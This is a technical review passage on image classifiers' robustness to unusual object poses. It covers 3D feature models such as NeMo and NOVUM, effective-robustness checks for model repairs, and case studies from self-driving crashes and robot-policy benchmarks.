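These tests cover occlusion, and there is good reason to doubt that the method would do as well on unseen poses. Each viewpoint group is a flat template, so the design is closer to stored views than to Biederman's geons. An overturned truck might match none of the four templates for its class. The occluder model would then explain most positions, and because it is the same for every class, those positions would give no evidence about the label.

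### Features on a 3D shape

A 3D shape can replace the separate templates, because a program can turn one shape to any viewpoint. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, placed a list of features at each corner of a triangle mesh. NeMo estimates an object's pose by a method called render-and-compare:

1. Run a convolutional network on the picture to get features f_i at each position.
2. Turn the mesh to each of 144 starting poses and render its stored features as a feature map.
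3. Keep the pose whose map is closest to the picture's features.
4. Adjust the pose in small steps to reduce the remaining difference.

If θ_r(i) is the stored feature that lands on position i, and β is an average background feature, the difference is

error(pose) = Σ_object ‖f_i − θ_r(i)‖² + Σ_background ‖f_i − β‖²

Comparing features works better than comparing pixels, because the features for a wheel can be similar on a red truck and a white one. Matching positions also requires the front and rear wheels to have different features, so NeMo's training pushes apart the features of different points on the object. Without this contrastive training, the share of estimates within 30 degrees of the correct pose fell from 86.7% to 69.7%.

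NeMo needs pose labels and a separate network for each of the 12 categories it covers, and it has to be given the object's category in advance. Replacing each category's detailed meshes with one plain box raised the share of estimates within 30 degrees of the true pose from 84.1% to 86.1%. A ResNet-50 trained for each category reached 87.6%, but only 43.9% of its estimates were within 10 degrees, compared with 61.0% for NeMo with the box.

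Wang and colleagues also trained NeMo only on front and rear views of objects and tested it on side views. They report that it generalised much better than the standard networks, and that for some categories it did about as well on side views as on familiar ones.

*NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to naming objects. It uses one shared network and represents each class by about 1,100 small 3D blobs spread over a box, each with its own features. During training, the program uses each picture's pose label to calculate where each blob falls in the picture. Training then makes the features at that position similar to the blob's features and different from those of distant blobs, other classes and the background.

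To name an object, NOVUM doesn't need to turn the box at all. Each position in the picture votes for each class with its best match:

S_y = Σ_i max( max_k f_i · C_k , max_n f_i · β_n )

Here C_k are the features of class y's blobs and β_n are background features shared by all classes. After classifying the object, NOVUM can estimate its pose by render-and-compare.

The table shows results on OOD-CV's unseen poses and on objects that are 60% to 80% covered. In the NeMo row, Jesslen and colleagues ran the separate model for every class and chose the class with the lowest error:

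| Network | Name, unseen pose | Pose within 30°, unseen pose | Name, mostly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.2% | 50.5% | 45.2% |
| Swin-T | 71.4% | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.2% | 43.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 49.4% |
| NeMo | 43.2% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| NOVUM | 88.1% | 24.8% | 59.2% |

NOVUM was by far the best at naming objects in unseen poses and the worst at estimating those poses. The pose results may contain a mistake, because NOVUM's five scores on OOD-CV average 50.2%, while the paper reports an average of 52.9%. Even if the whole discrepancy came from the score for unseen poses, the corrected score would be 38.2%, still well below ResNet-50's.

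The low score conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that 3D representations work better on new poses, and with NeMo's results on side views. Side views differ from front and rear views mainly in azimuth, which the 144 starting poses cover in 12 steps. The starting poses include only four elevations and three in-plane rotations, so the search may begin too far from a tipped object's actual pose. The choice of starting poses clearly matters, since NeMo's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.7% to 54.9% when it had only one.

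NOVUM's lead in naming objects is probably smaller than the table suggests. On the first version of OOD-CV, Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on unseen poses and 78.7% on new backgrounds, while the ResNet-50 in the NOVUM comparison scored 61.2% and 45.1%. The two tests used different versions of the dataset and different training, and Zhao and colleagues cropped each picture to the object. But a standard network can evidently do much better than the one NOVUM beat, and against a score of 73.8%, NOVUM's lead on unseen poses would be about 14 points instead of 27.

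### What the 3D shape contributes

Jesslen and colleagues trained the standard networks to predict pose as well as class, so extra labels alone don't explain NOVUM's lead. But a pose label guides NOVUM's features in much more detail. NOVUM uses the label to link hundreds of positions in the picture to points on the object, while a standard network learns to predict three angles for the whole picture.

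Jesslen and colleagues also replaced the 1,100 blobs with a single list of features per class, which needs no pose labels:

| Version | Fully visible | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of features | 93.2% | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| Box, no background features | 99.3% | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| Box with background features | 99.5% | 88.3% | 59.2% |
| Sphere with background features | 99.3% | 87.9% | 59.0% |

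Jesslen and colleagues attribute a difference of up to 15 points to the geometry, but that figure compares the first row with the third. Comparing the first row with the second is fairer, since the single-list version had no background features, and the largest difference there is 9 points. Even that comparison changes two things, because the single list removes the shape and reduces 1,100 part features to one. A version with 1,100 features per class, obtained by clustering as in compositional networks, would show how much the shape adds. Jesslen and colleagues tested only the third version, the full NOVUM, on unseen poses.

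The other evidence suggests that the exact shape matters little for naming objects. A sphere worked as well as a box, and NOVUM's voting does not use the positions of the parts. NeMo uses those positions and was much worse at naming, although its features had never been trained to distinguish classes.

NOVUM's success on unseen poses may therefore come mainly from good local features. A wheel still looks like a wheel on an overturned truck, even if the program can't work out the truck's orientation. But shuffling the votes leaves the score unchanged, as in BagNets, so NOVUM might also label a heap of truck parts a truck. Its features do draw on a wide area of the picture, so they may carry some information about arrangement. Object anagrams would test whether NOVUM is sensitive to how parts are arranged.

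Compositional networks give clearer evidence that structure can help without extra labels, because they learn from class labels alone. But most of the benefit came from training the parts to describe the network's features as well as to separate the classes. When Kortylewski and colleagues removed the two training terms that make the clusters and templates fit the features, average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the ordinary network's 83.4%.

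### Learning a shared shape from video

Pose labels are slow to produce. Zhao and colleagues spent about 15 minutes on each picture they annotated for OOD-CV. Video can provide 3D information with less manual work, because a program can work out the camera's movement from overlapping frames, a technique called structure from motion.

Each video gives only relative poses, though. Two people who film two trucks get two sets of axes, and nothing in the geometry says which end of each truck is the front. Earlier systems such as UOP3D and Common3D learned shapes from video but needed category labels and a separate model for each category. Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, trained one model on about 160,000 videos without pose labels, using a plain cube as the shape for every object:

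1. Compute the camera positions for each video and roughly line up the object's longest dimensions with the cube's axes.
2. Have a network match every pixel of the object to a point on the cube.
3. Find the single rotation of the video's axes that best agrees with these matches across four frames.
4. Use the rotated axes to work out which point on the cube each pixel should match, and train the network on those answers.
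5. Repeat, so that the matches and the rotations improve together.

If x̂ is the point that the network predicts for a pixel and x is the point according to the video's own axes, step 3 finds

R = argmin_R Σ w ‖x̂ − R x‖²

where w is larger for more confident predictions. The network began with pretrained features in which one truck's cab already resembles another's, so cabs tend to end up on the same face of the cube. This means that some of the knowledge about front and back probably came from pretraining.

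On PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs with pose labels, 79.8% of the model's estimates were within 30 degrees of the labeled pose. This share fell to 55.0% without the rotation in step 3, and to 28.0% with one frame per video instead of four. Using a sphere instead of a cube lowered it by only 4.3 points. The shape again mattered less than how the system linked pictures to it.

Fischer and colleagues also measured how more data affected results on seven PASCAL3D+ categories. With 50 videos per category, their method scored 68.1% and Common3D scored 75.3%. Their method's score rose to 81.6% with every available video of those categories, and to 85.9% when videos of all the other categories were added. The more detailed shape model did better with equal data, but the shared cube allowed one model to learn from far more objects.

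Over five benchmarks, the model averaged 61.8%, compared with 58.6% for Orient Anything V2, which was trained with pose labels, and 27.7% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Most of the lead over Orient Anything V2 comes from one benchmark, REAL275. Without it, the averages are 59.8% and 59.0%, which is still a good result for a model trained without pose labels. Scoring did require some labelled pictures to find which face of the cube corresponds to each benchmark's "front".

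The model also works on new kinds of object. On 32 categories absent from the videos' category list, such as ferris wheels and hovercraft, it scored 52.0%, compared with 55.5% on 157 other categories. It performs worse on symmetrical objects, and its accuracy drops sharply when more than about half of an object is hidden.

These scores measure pose estimation, and Fischer and colleagues did not test whether the cube helps a network name objects. But the matches between pixels and cube could replace the pose labels that NOVUM needs, which would allow training on the 1,067 categories in the video collection instead of 12. Training a second version with the same number of part features, but with clusters in place of the cube, would show whether a 3D shape helps a network name an overturned truck.

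## Checking whether a gain carries over

After repairing a network, a team usually has only higher accuracy on unusual poses as evidence that the repair worked. That gain may reflect better recognition overall. It may also be limited to the classes whose training pictures changed, or disappear when objects are hidden rather than turned. If the network was trained on pictures from the web, its training data may have included the test poses long before the repair. Each possibility needs its own check, because a repair can pass one and fail another.

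### Better at poses or better at everything

Classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. For networks with no special treatment, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on other photographs, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where many objects are rotated.

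The relationship is close to a straight line once accuracies become log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If x is a network's accuracy on the standard test, the trend predicts an accuracy β(x) on the shifted test:

logit(β(x)) = w logit(x) + b

The constants w and b come from fitting the line to networks that nobody has repaired. Effective robustness ρ is the accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on the standard test)

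Suppose a repair raises a network's accuracy on unusual poses from 50% to 62%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75% to 81.8%. Suppose also that the trend has w = 1 and b = −ln 3, which means that it divides the odds of a correct answer by three:

| | Standard accuracy | Odds | Odds ÷ 3 | Predicted on unusual poses | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
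| After | 81.8% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 62% |

The trend accounts for 10 of the 12 points, so the repair added only 2. The drop in accuracy is also misleading here. It shrinks from 25 points to about 20, but it would have shrunk to about 22 for any network that moved along the trend.

The other 10 points are still useful to the network's users, but they aren't evidence that the repair made the network more robust to pose. A better general-purpose network might have provided the same 10 points with less effort.

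Even the 2 points could be noise. With 1,000 independent test images, the margin of error on 62% is about 3 points, and the line doesn't fit perfectly. It would be safer to apply the same repair to several networks and see whether they all end up above the line.

A network can also end up above the line by getting worse. Taori and colleagues looked at adversarially trained networks on video, counting the worst answer among neighbouring frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one of the two video tests. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without the treatment. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness:

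τ = (shifted accuracy after the repair) − (shifted accuracy before)

In the worked example, τ is 12 points and ρ is 2. A repair fails this check if either number is negative or indistinguishable from zero.

By this standard, few methods had worked by 2020. Some networks trained on far more data did slightly better than the trend, but not reliably. An EfficientNet-L2 trained by Noisy Student with 300 million extra images gained 1.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below the trend. The EfficientNet also lost the least accuracy in Abbas and Deny's test of rotated objects. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of its size, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites this as a reason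 to rule out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness. That fits the controlled experiments on poses, where variety mattered more than quantity.

### Where the trend breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for many other shifts. Changing a network's design, training time or training set size moved it along the line but not off it. For one task, estimating the pose of household objects, the line fitted with an R² of 0.975. However, the shifted images had new lighting and textures, so the result doesn't show that accuracy on new poses follows a line. To check that, a tester has to plot the results of a few dozen unrepaired networks on the pose test and see whether they fall on a line.

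On some tests, accuracy on familiar images has no useful linear relationship with accuracy on new ones. When Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides, networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. Adding Gaussian noise to small photographs also weakened the relationship. For pictures from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. A repaired network that was pretrained should therefore be compared with other pretrained networks.

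When a test is built from one network's failures, accuracy on it can stop rising in a straight line with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. If a single straight line were fitted to all the networks, the better ones would look robust because of how the test was built. ImageNet-V and the hard views in VIAT's experiments also come from searching for a classifier's errors, so scores on them could follow the same pattern.

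Wrong labels in the training set can reverse the slope. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colours partly predicted the correct label, and satellite photographs with a similar shortcut. With enough wrong labels in training, the models that did best on the standard test did worst on the shifted one. For the satellite photographs, stopping training before the network had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual slope. This could matter for pose repairs that rely on automatic captions, because mistakes in captioning unusual views put wrong labels on the images that the repair needs labelled correctly.

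A good line can also hide a group of pictures that behaves differently. Take an invented test in which 80% of the objects are slightly turned and 20% are upside down:

| | Slightly turned | Upside down | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Newer network | 80% | 30% | 70% |

When results for all poses are pooled, a newer network can look better overall even though it has become worse at upside-down objects. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this kind of pooling is often why accuracy on a shifted test appears to rise with standard accuracy. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how they trained thousands of models and searched the shifted test for pictures that the models with the highest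 standard accuracy tended to get wrong. Such a search would find some pictures by chance in any large test, but the finding is more convincing because the subsets have something in common that a person can recognise. For poses, a tester can avoid the search by dividing the test into ranges of angles in advance and plotting each range separately.

The last difficulty is deciding which photographs count as standard. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the standard test didn't match its training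 data, because lower accuracy on the standard test leads to a lower prediction of accuracy on the shifted test.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b

For CLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, average effective robustness across four tests fell from 5.96 points to zero. On ObjectNet alone, their lead over the ImageNet classifiers shrank from 6.1 points to 0.6. Even with two standard tests, the predictions for ObjectNet were off by an average of 2.4 points, more than the 2 points in the worked example.

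Does this mean that CLIP's varied training data gave it no advantage? I don't think the numbers can support that.

If LAION contains more overturned trucks than ImageNet, a test drawn from LAION will too. Controlling for accuracy on that test removes from the score the advantage a model gains by training on those extra trucks, although someone choosing an encoder would still benefit from that advantage. The two-test version mainly shows whether a training method achieves more than its data would suggest. It works only when the training data is known, which excludes most commercial vision-language models.

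### Gains in other classes

A repair often changes the training pictures of only some classes, because only those have 3D models or enough photographs. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, asked whether a network that learns to ignore a change in its common classes also ignores it in its rare ones. They used training sets in which a few classes had many pictures and most had few, and in which changes such as rotation affected every class alike. They measured invariance by how much the network's probabilities p changed when a transformation T altered the picture:

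change = average of Σ_k p(k | x) ln [p(k | x) / p(k | Tx)]

A change of zero means that the network gives the same probabilities for the upright and turned pictures. If it gives "truck" 0.9 and "bus" 0.1 for the upright picture, and 0.8 and 0.2 for the turned one, the change is 0.04. If it instead gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the turned picture, the change is 0.37.

Invariance was much weaker in the rare classes, although the same rotations applied to them. Zhou and colleagues improved it by training a generator to imitate such changes and applying it to the rare classes, in effect supplying the missing images. Perin and Deny found a similar pattern with rotated digits. The airplane experiments were more encouraging, but only for turns that resemble in-plane rotations.

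Some classes may lose accuracy even when the average rises. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without random cropping. Cropping is a standard way to raise average accuracy, but with it, accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. Such losses are easy to miss in an average. If 90 classes gain 2 points each and 10 lose 8 points each, the average still rises by 1 point.

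Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that many of the classes harmed by augmentation were ambiguous, often appeared in the same photograph as another class, or differed from a similar class only in fine details. Some of the reported losses came from photographs with more than one correct label. In the other cases, augmentation had made the network more likely to predict one of two similar classes over the other, and using different augmentation for the affected classes recovered some of the accuracy.

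The same could happen with poses. From above, a delivery van and a minibus both look like pale rectangles. If the team adds overhead renders of vans only, the network may start to label overhead minibuses as vans, and accuracy on vans will rise partly for that reason. A table of the classes the network confuses before and after the repair would show this.

Each class has few test pictures, so accuracy on some classes will appear to fall by chance. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 photographs per class, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points for a class at 68% accuracy. The team should train several copies of the network with different random starts, and collect more test pictures of any class whose accuracy falls repeatedly. The repair fails this check if such a class really is worse. It also fails if the team has claimed a general improvement but classes without new training pictures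 gain nothing.

### Gains under other changes

Training on one kind of distortion can help little with another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did poorly on most others. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't help with uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

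Taori and colleagues similarly found that robustness to artificial distortions often doesn't carry over to new photographs. Across networks given robustness treatments or extra training data, effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A few distortions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but training on them didn't produce substantial robustness on new photographs. The methods that failed to help with new poses in OOD-CV were also designed for altered pixels and textures.

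Tests of the same supposed weakness can give conflicting results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined methods meant to stop networks relying on misleading cues such as backgrounds. The best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that training on a target set of images can raise accuracy on that set while reducing robustness to other shifts.

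It is harder to tell how pose training affects robustness to occlusion, context or new arrangements, because VIAT's results on ObjectNet and Omniview-Tuning's results on artistic pictures don't isolate any of the three.

Training on renders of objects in many poses may affect other kinds of robustness differently. Turning an object hides some of its parts, so training on many views might also help when another object, such as a bush, hides them. Pasting renders onto random backgrounds could make a network rely less on context, even if every render showed the object upright. A network that learns to give the same answer for every view might do so by counting parts, which would make it worse at noticing when they are in the wrong places.

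A direct test would train three copies of the same network:

| Training pictures | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | – |
| Photographs and renders in usual poses | The effect of renders and their backgrounds |
| Photographs and the same number of renders in all poses | The effect of the added poses |

The team would then test all three on each nuisance factor in OOD-CV-v2, and on object anagrams for arrangement. Small effects would be hard to detect. The first version of OOD-CV averaged 52 pictures per factor and class, or about 520 per factor, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 70% accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on that version, object detection and pose estimation suffered most from new contexts and shapes, while classification suffered most from other factors, so a gain in classification may not carry over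 to detection.

The repair fails this check if it lowers accuracy on another factor that matters in use. If accuracy on the other factors stays the same, the repair may still be a good one for pose, but it would be misleading to call the network "robust" without saying what it is robust to.

### Poses the model may already have seen

ObjectNet and OOD-CV were built to be unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet. A training set of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web may include news photographs of overturned trucks, product pictures from every side, renders from websites that distribute 3D models, and even the test pictures themselves. ObjectNet's red border helps to find exact copies, but not other pictures of the same kind of object in the same pose. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that such contamination may be one reason the usual tests of new image styles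 are too easy for CLIP.

Removing suspicious pictures and training again gives better evidence. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using an encoder's features.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that one.
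3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains, and test it again.

After pruning, LAION was no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of test pictures in the training data can't explain most of its success.

This kind of pruning still leaves many relevant pictures in place, because removing the closest matches to one photograph of an overturned truck doesn't remove every picture of an overturned truck. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered training pictures by style instead. The choice of training pictures strongly affected CLIP's effective robustness on drawings and other stylised images but barely affected it on natural photographs, because the filter had not removed natural photographs. ObjectNet-style tests would need a comparable filter for poses. A pose estimator could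 sort the training pictures, but it would probably make most of its mistakes on the unusual poses it would be used to find.

Another approach is to invent test images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this for distortions. It argues that blur and compression are now common in training data, and replaces them with six artificial distortions, one of which rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic. These were difficult for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. So at least some models cope with distortions they have probably never seen.

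A tester can't invent new rotations, because the possible rotations are the same for every object, but can make new objects and keep their 3D models off the web until the test is over. People should identify or match the new objects too. If a model does much worse on them than on a public set while people do equally well on both, familiarity probably raised the model's score on the public set.

Training CLIP on a controlled mixture of pictures avoids the uncertainty. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues chose which styles of picture the model saw and which classes appeared in each style. The model needed a variety of styles to handle both a completely new style and new classes in a style it had partly seen. Surprisingly, if training showed only some classes as sketches, the model could do worse on sketches of the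 others than if it had seen no sketches at all. The study varied style rather than pose, but a team that renders only 40 of its 100 classes from below runs the same risk with the other 60.

The newest broad test, OODConceptBench, includes viewpoint as one of seven categories. To build it, Luo, Yang and colleagues (*What Remains OOD?*, 2026) collected pictures for 560 short phrases from web searches and image generators. They removed pictures that resembled ImageNet's common classes or a set of rarer ones, which left 30,752. A hard subset contains the 14,285 pictures that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 matched least well to their phrases.

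They tested 37 encoders of the CLIP type. A model recognises a picture if its similarity to the correct phrase exceeds a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set so that only about 5% of ordinary background pictures would match any phrase that strongly. This is more lenient than naming an object, because another phrase may match the picture better. The table shows average recognition by year of release. The 2024 figures for viewpoint are averages of the paper's results for its three models from that year:

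| Year | All categories, hard subset | Viewpoint and scale, full set | Viewpoint and scale, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.8% | 60.3% | 24.2% |
| 2024 | 51.4% | 77.7% | 59.2% |
| 2025 | 52.4% | 69.8% | 57.2% |

From 2024 to 2025, the overall score on the hard subset rose slightly while scores in five of the seven categories, including viewpoint and scale, declined. Luo and colleagues rightly conclude that an overall gain doesn't imply a gain in every category. But the table provides little evidence about progress over time, because it compares only three models from 2024 with four from 2025, and one of the 2024 models is larger than any of the 2025 models. Without that model, the 2024 average for viewpoint on the hard subset would be 55.8%, and the decline would become a small rise, though the decline on the full set would remain.

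The 33-point rise on the hard subset since 2021 is also inflated. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and the examples in the hard subset were chosen because one of those models matched them weakly. On the full set, the rise is 9.5 points.

Despite its name, OODConceptBench can't establish that a model has never seen a viewpoint. Luo and colleagues call a concept out-of-distribution for a model when the model fails to recognise it for any reason. They compared the pictures with ImageNet, not with the models' training data, and nearly half of the full set came from web searches. The viewpoint category also covers scale, so a low score in it may have nothing to do with pose.

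### Reporting a repair

A report on a repair should let a reader carry out these checks without access to the team's network. For the truck classifier, the procedure could be:

1. Before starting, set aside some objects, some ranges of poses and at least one renderer. Set aside photographs of real objects in unusual poses as well.
2. Divide what was set aside into a development test, for choosing between versions of the repair, and a final test that nobody uses until the choice is made.
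3. Train a control network with the same number of added pictures, all in usual poses.
4. Run the original, the control and the repaired network on the final test once. Report accuracy for new objects, new poses and the new renderer separately, and then for all three together.
5. Give standard accuracy, relative robustness and effective robustness, with error bars that count objects instead of images. Name the networks that determined the trend and show how well it fits.
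6. Publish accuracy for every class and every range of poses, and list the classes that became worse in repeated training runs.
7. Report accuracy under occlusion, in new contexts and with new arrangements, even if the repair wasn't meant to affect them.
8. State what is known about the encoder's training data. If it came from the web, describe the poses as unusual and not as unseen.

Researchers can easily forget to test on images from a different renderer than the one used in training. VIAT was tested on objects it hadn't been trained on, but the same kind of renderer produced the training and test images. Most of its large gain on those test images didn't carry over to ObjectNet's photographs.

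The untouched final test also guards against exaggerating a gain by picking the version with the best score. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a repair, none of which has any effect, and measures each on a separate set of 1,000 images. The standard error at 62% accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the best of the 20 would look nearly 3 points better than it is. Testing every version on the same images reduces the exaggeration because the errors partly cancel, but it could still be as large as the 2-point gain in the worked example.

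## Testing vehicles and robots that act on what they see

Accuracy on still images, even those showing unusual poses, measures only the first step in how a self-driving car responds to an object. If the car mislabels an overturned truck, it uses the wrong label to predict what the truck will do next, and brakes or steers according to that prediction. The car's movement then changes what its cameras record.

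Average accuracy per image does not show how long errors last. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten pictures from a given second would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a view that causes one miss will probably cause the next. A detector that works for 19 seconds and fails throughout the 20th also has 95% accuracy, but it is far more dangerous than one whose misses are scattered.

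A robot's own errors can lead it to unfamiliar views. If an arm reaches slightly too far left, the camera on its wrist may see a mug from an angle that never occurred in training, which can make the next movement worse.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the software's labels and predictions.

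The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary.

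| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
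| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The effect of losing the previous positions is easy to calculate. If an object was at x₁ and is at x₂ a time Δ later, the simplest prediction for a time τ ahead is

x = x₂ + τ (x₂ − x₁) / Δ

Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres to the left of the car's path and was 5.7 metres away half a second earlier. She is walking towards the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about 3.6 seconds. Without the earlier position, x₁, the program can't calculate her speed from her positions. If it assumes a speed of zero, it predicts that she will stay 5 metres away.

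The crash involved faults in both perception and prediction. The sensors detected the woman in time, but the perception was faulty because the software kept changing her label and never labelled her as a pedestrian. The prediction was faulty because the software discarded her previous positions when the label changed, and because its possible goals did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A steady wrong label might have done less harm, because the software would have kept her track. But it could still have predicted her path wrongly by assuming the typical goal for that label. It did this 2.5 seconds before impact, when it predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along its lane.

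Even after the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added over concerns about false alarms. By then, the maximum braking it was allowed to apply could not prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated that system with ideal sensors and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

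The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The timeline does not show that missing training pictures caused the wrong labels. Most of those labels came from lidar, so the crash is also poor evidence about how networks recognise photographs.

### Waymo's towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup extended into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was injured, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which received new software by 12 January 2024.

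Waymo (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. The recall report documents this fault in prediction but doesn't say that the software missed or mislabelled the pickup. It leaves the field for the defect's cause blank and gives no evidence about training data.

One way such an error could arise is from assuming that vehicles move in the direction they point. If a towed truck moves at speed v but points at an angle ψ to its direction of travel, a prediction based on its orientation will be wrong sideways by

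v t sin ψ

after t seconds. At 10 metres per second and 20 degrees, the error after two seconds is 6.8 metres, nearly two lanes. A perfect estimate of the truck's pose wouldn't prevent this error. (Waymo has not said in the recall report how its predictor worked.)

### Moving the camera, the robot or the object

Robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, are easier to test in quantity. Many are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot arm movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where objects start.

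Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made larger changes of seven kinds, including moving the room camera, changing the arm's starting joint angles, and adding or moving objects. Some camera changes doubled its distance from the scene, and others moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the ten policies completed:

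| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Robot start | Object layout | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% |

Across all ten, the average drop was 62 points for camera changes and 60 for changes to the robot's starting position, compared with about 30 each for layout and lighting. The camera result concerns pose directly. Changing the arm's starting position doesn't change the objects' poses as seen by the room camera, so those failures are better evidence of problems with choosing movements than with recognising objects.

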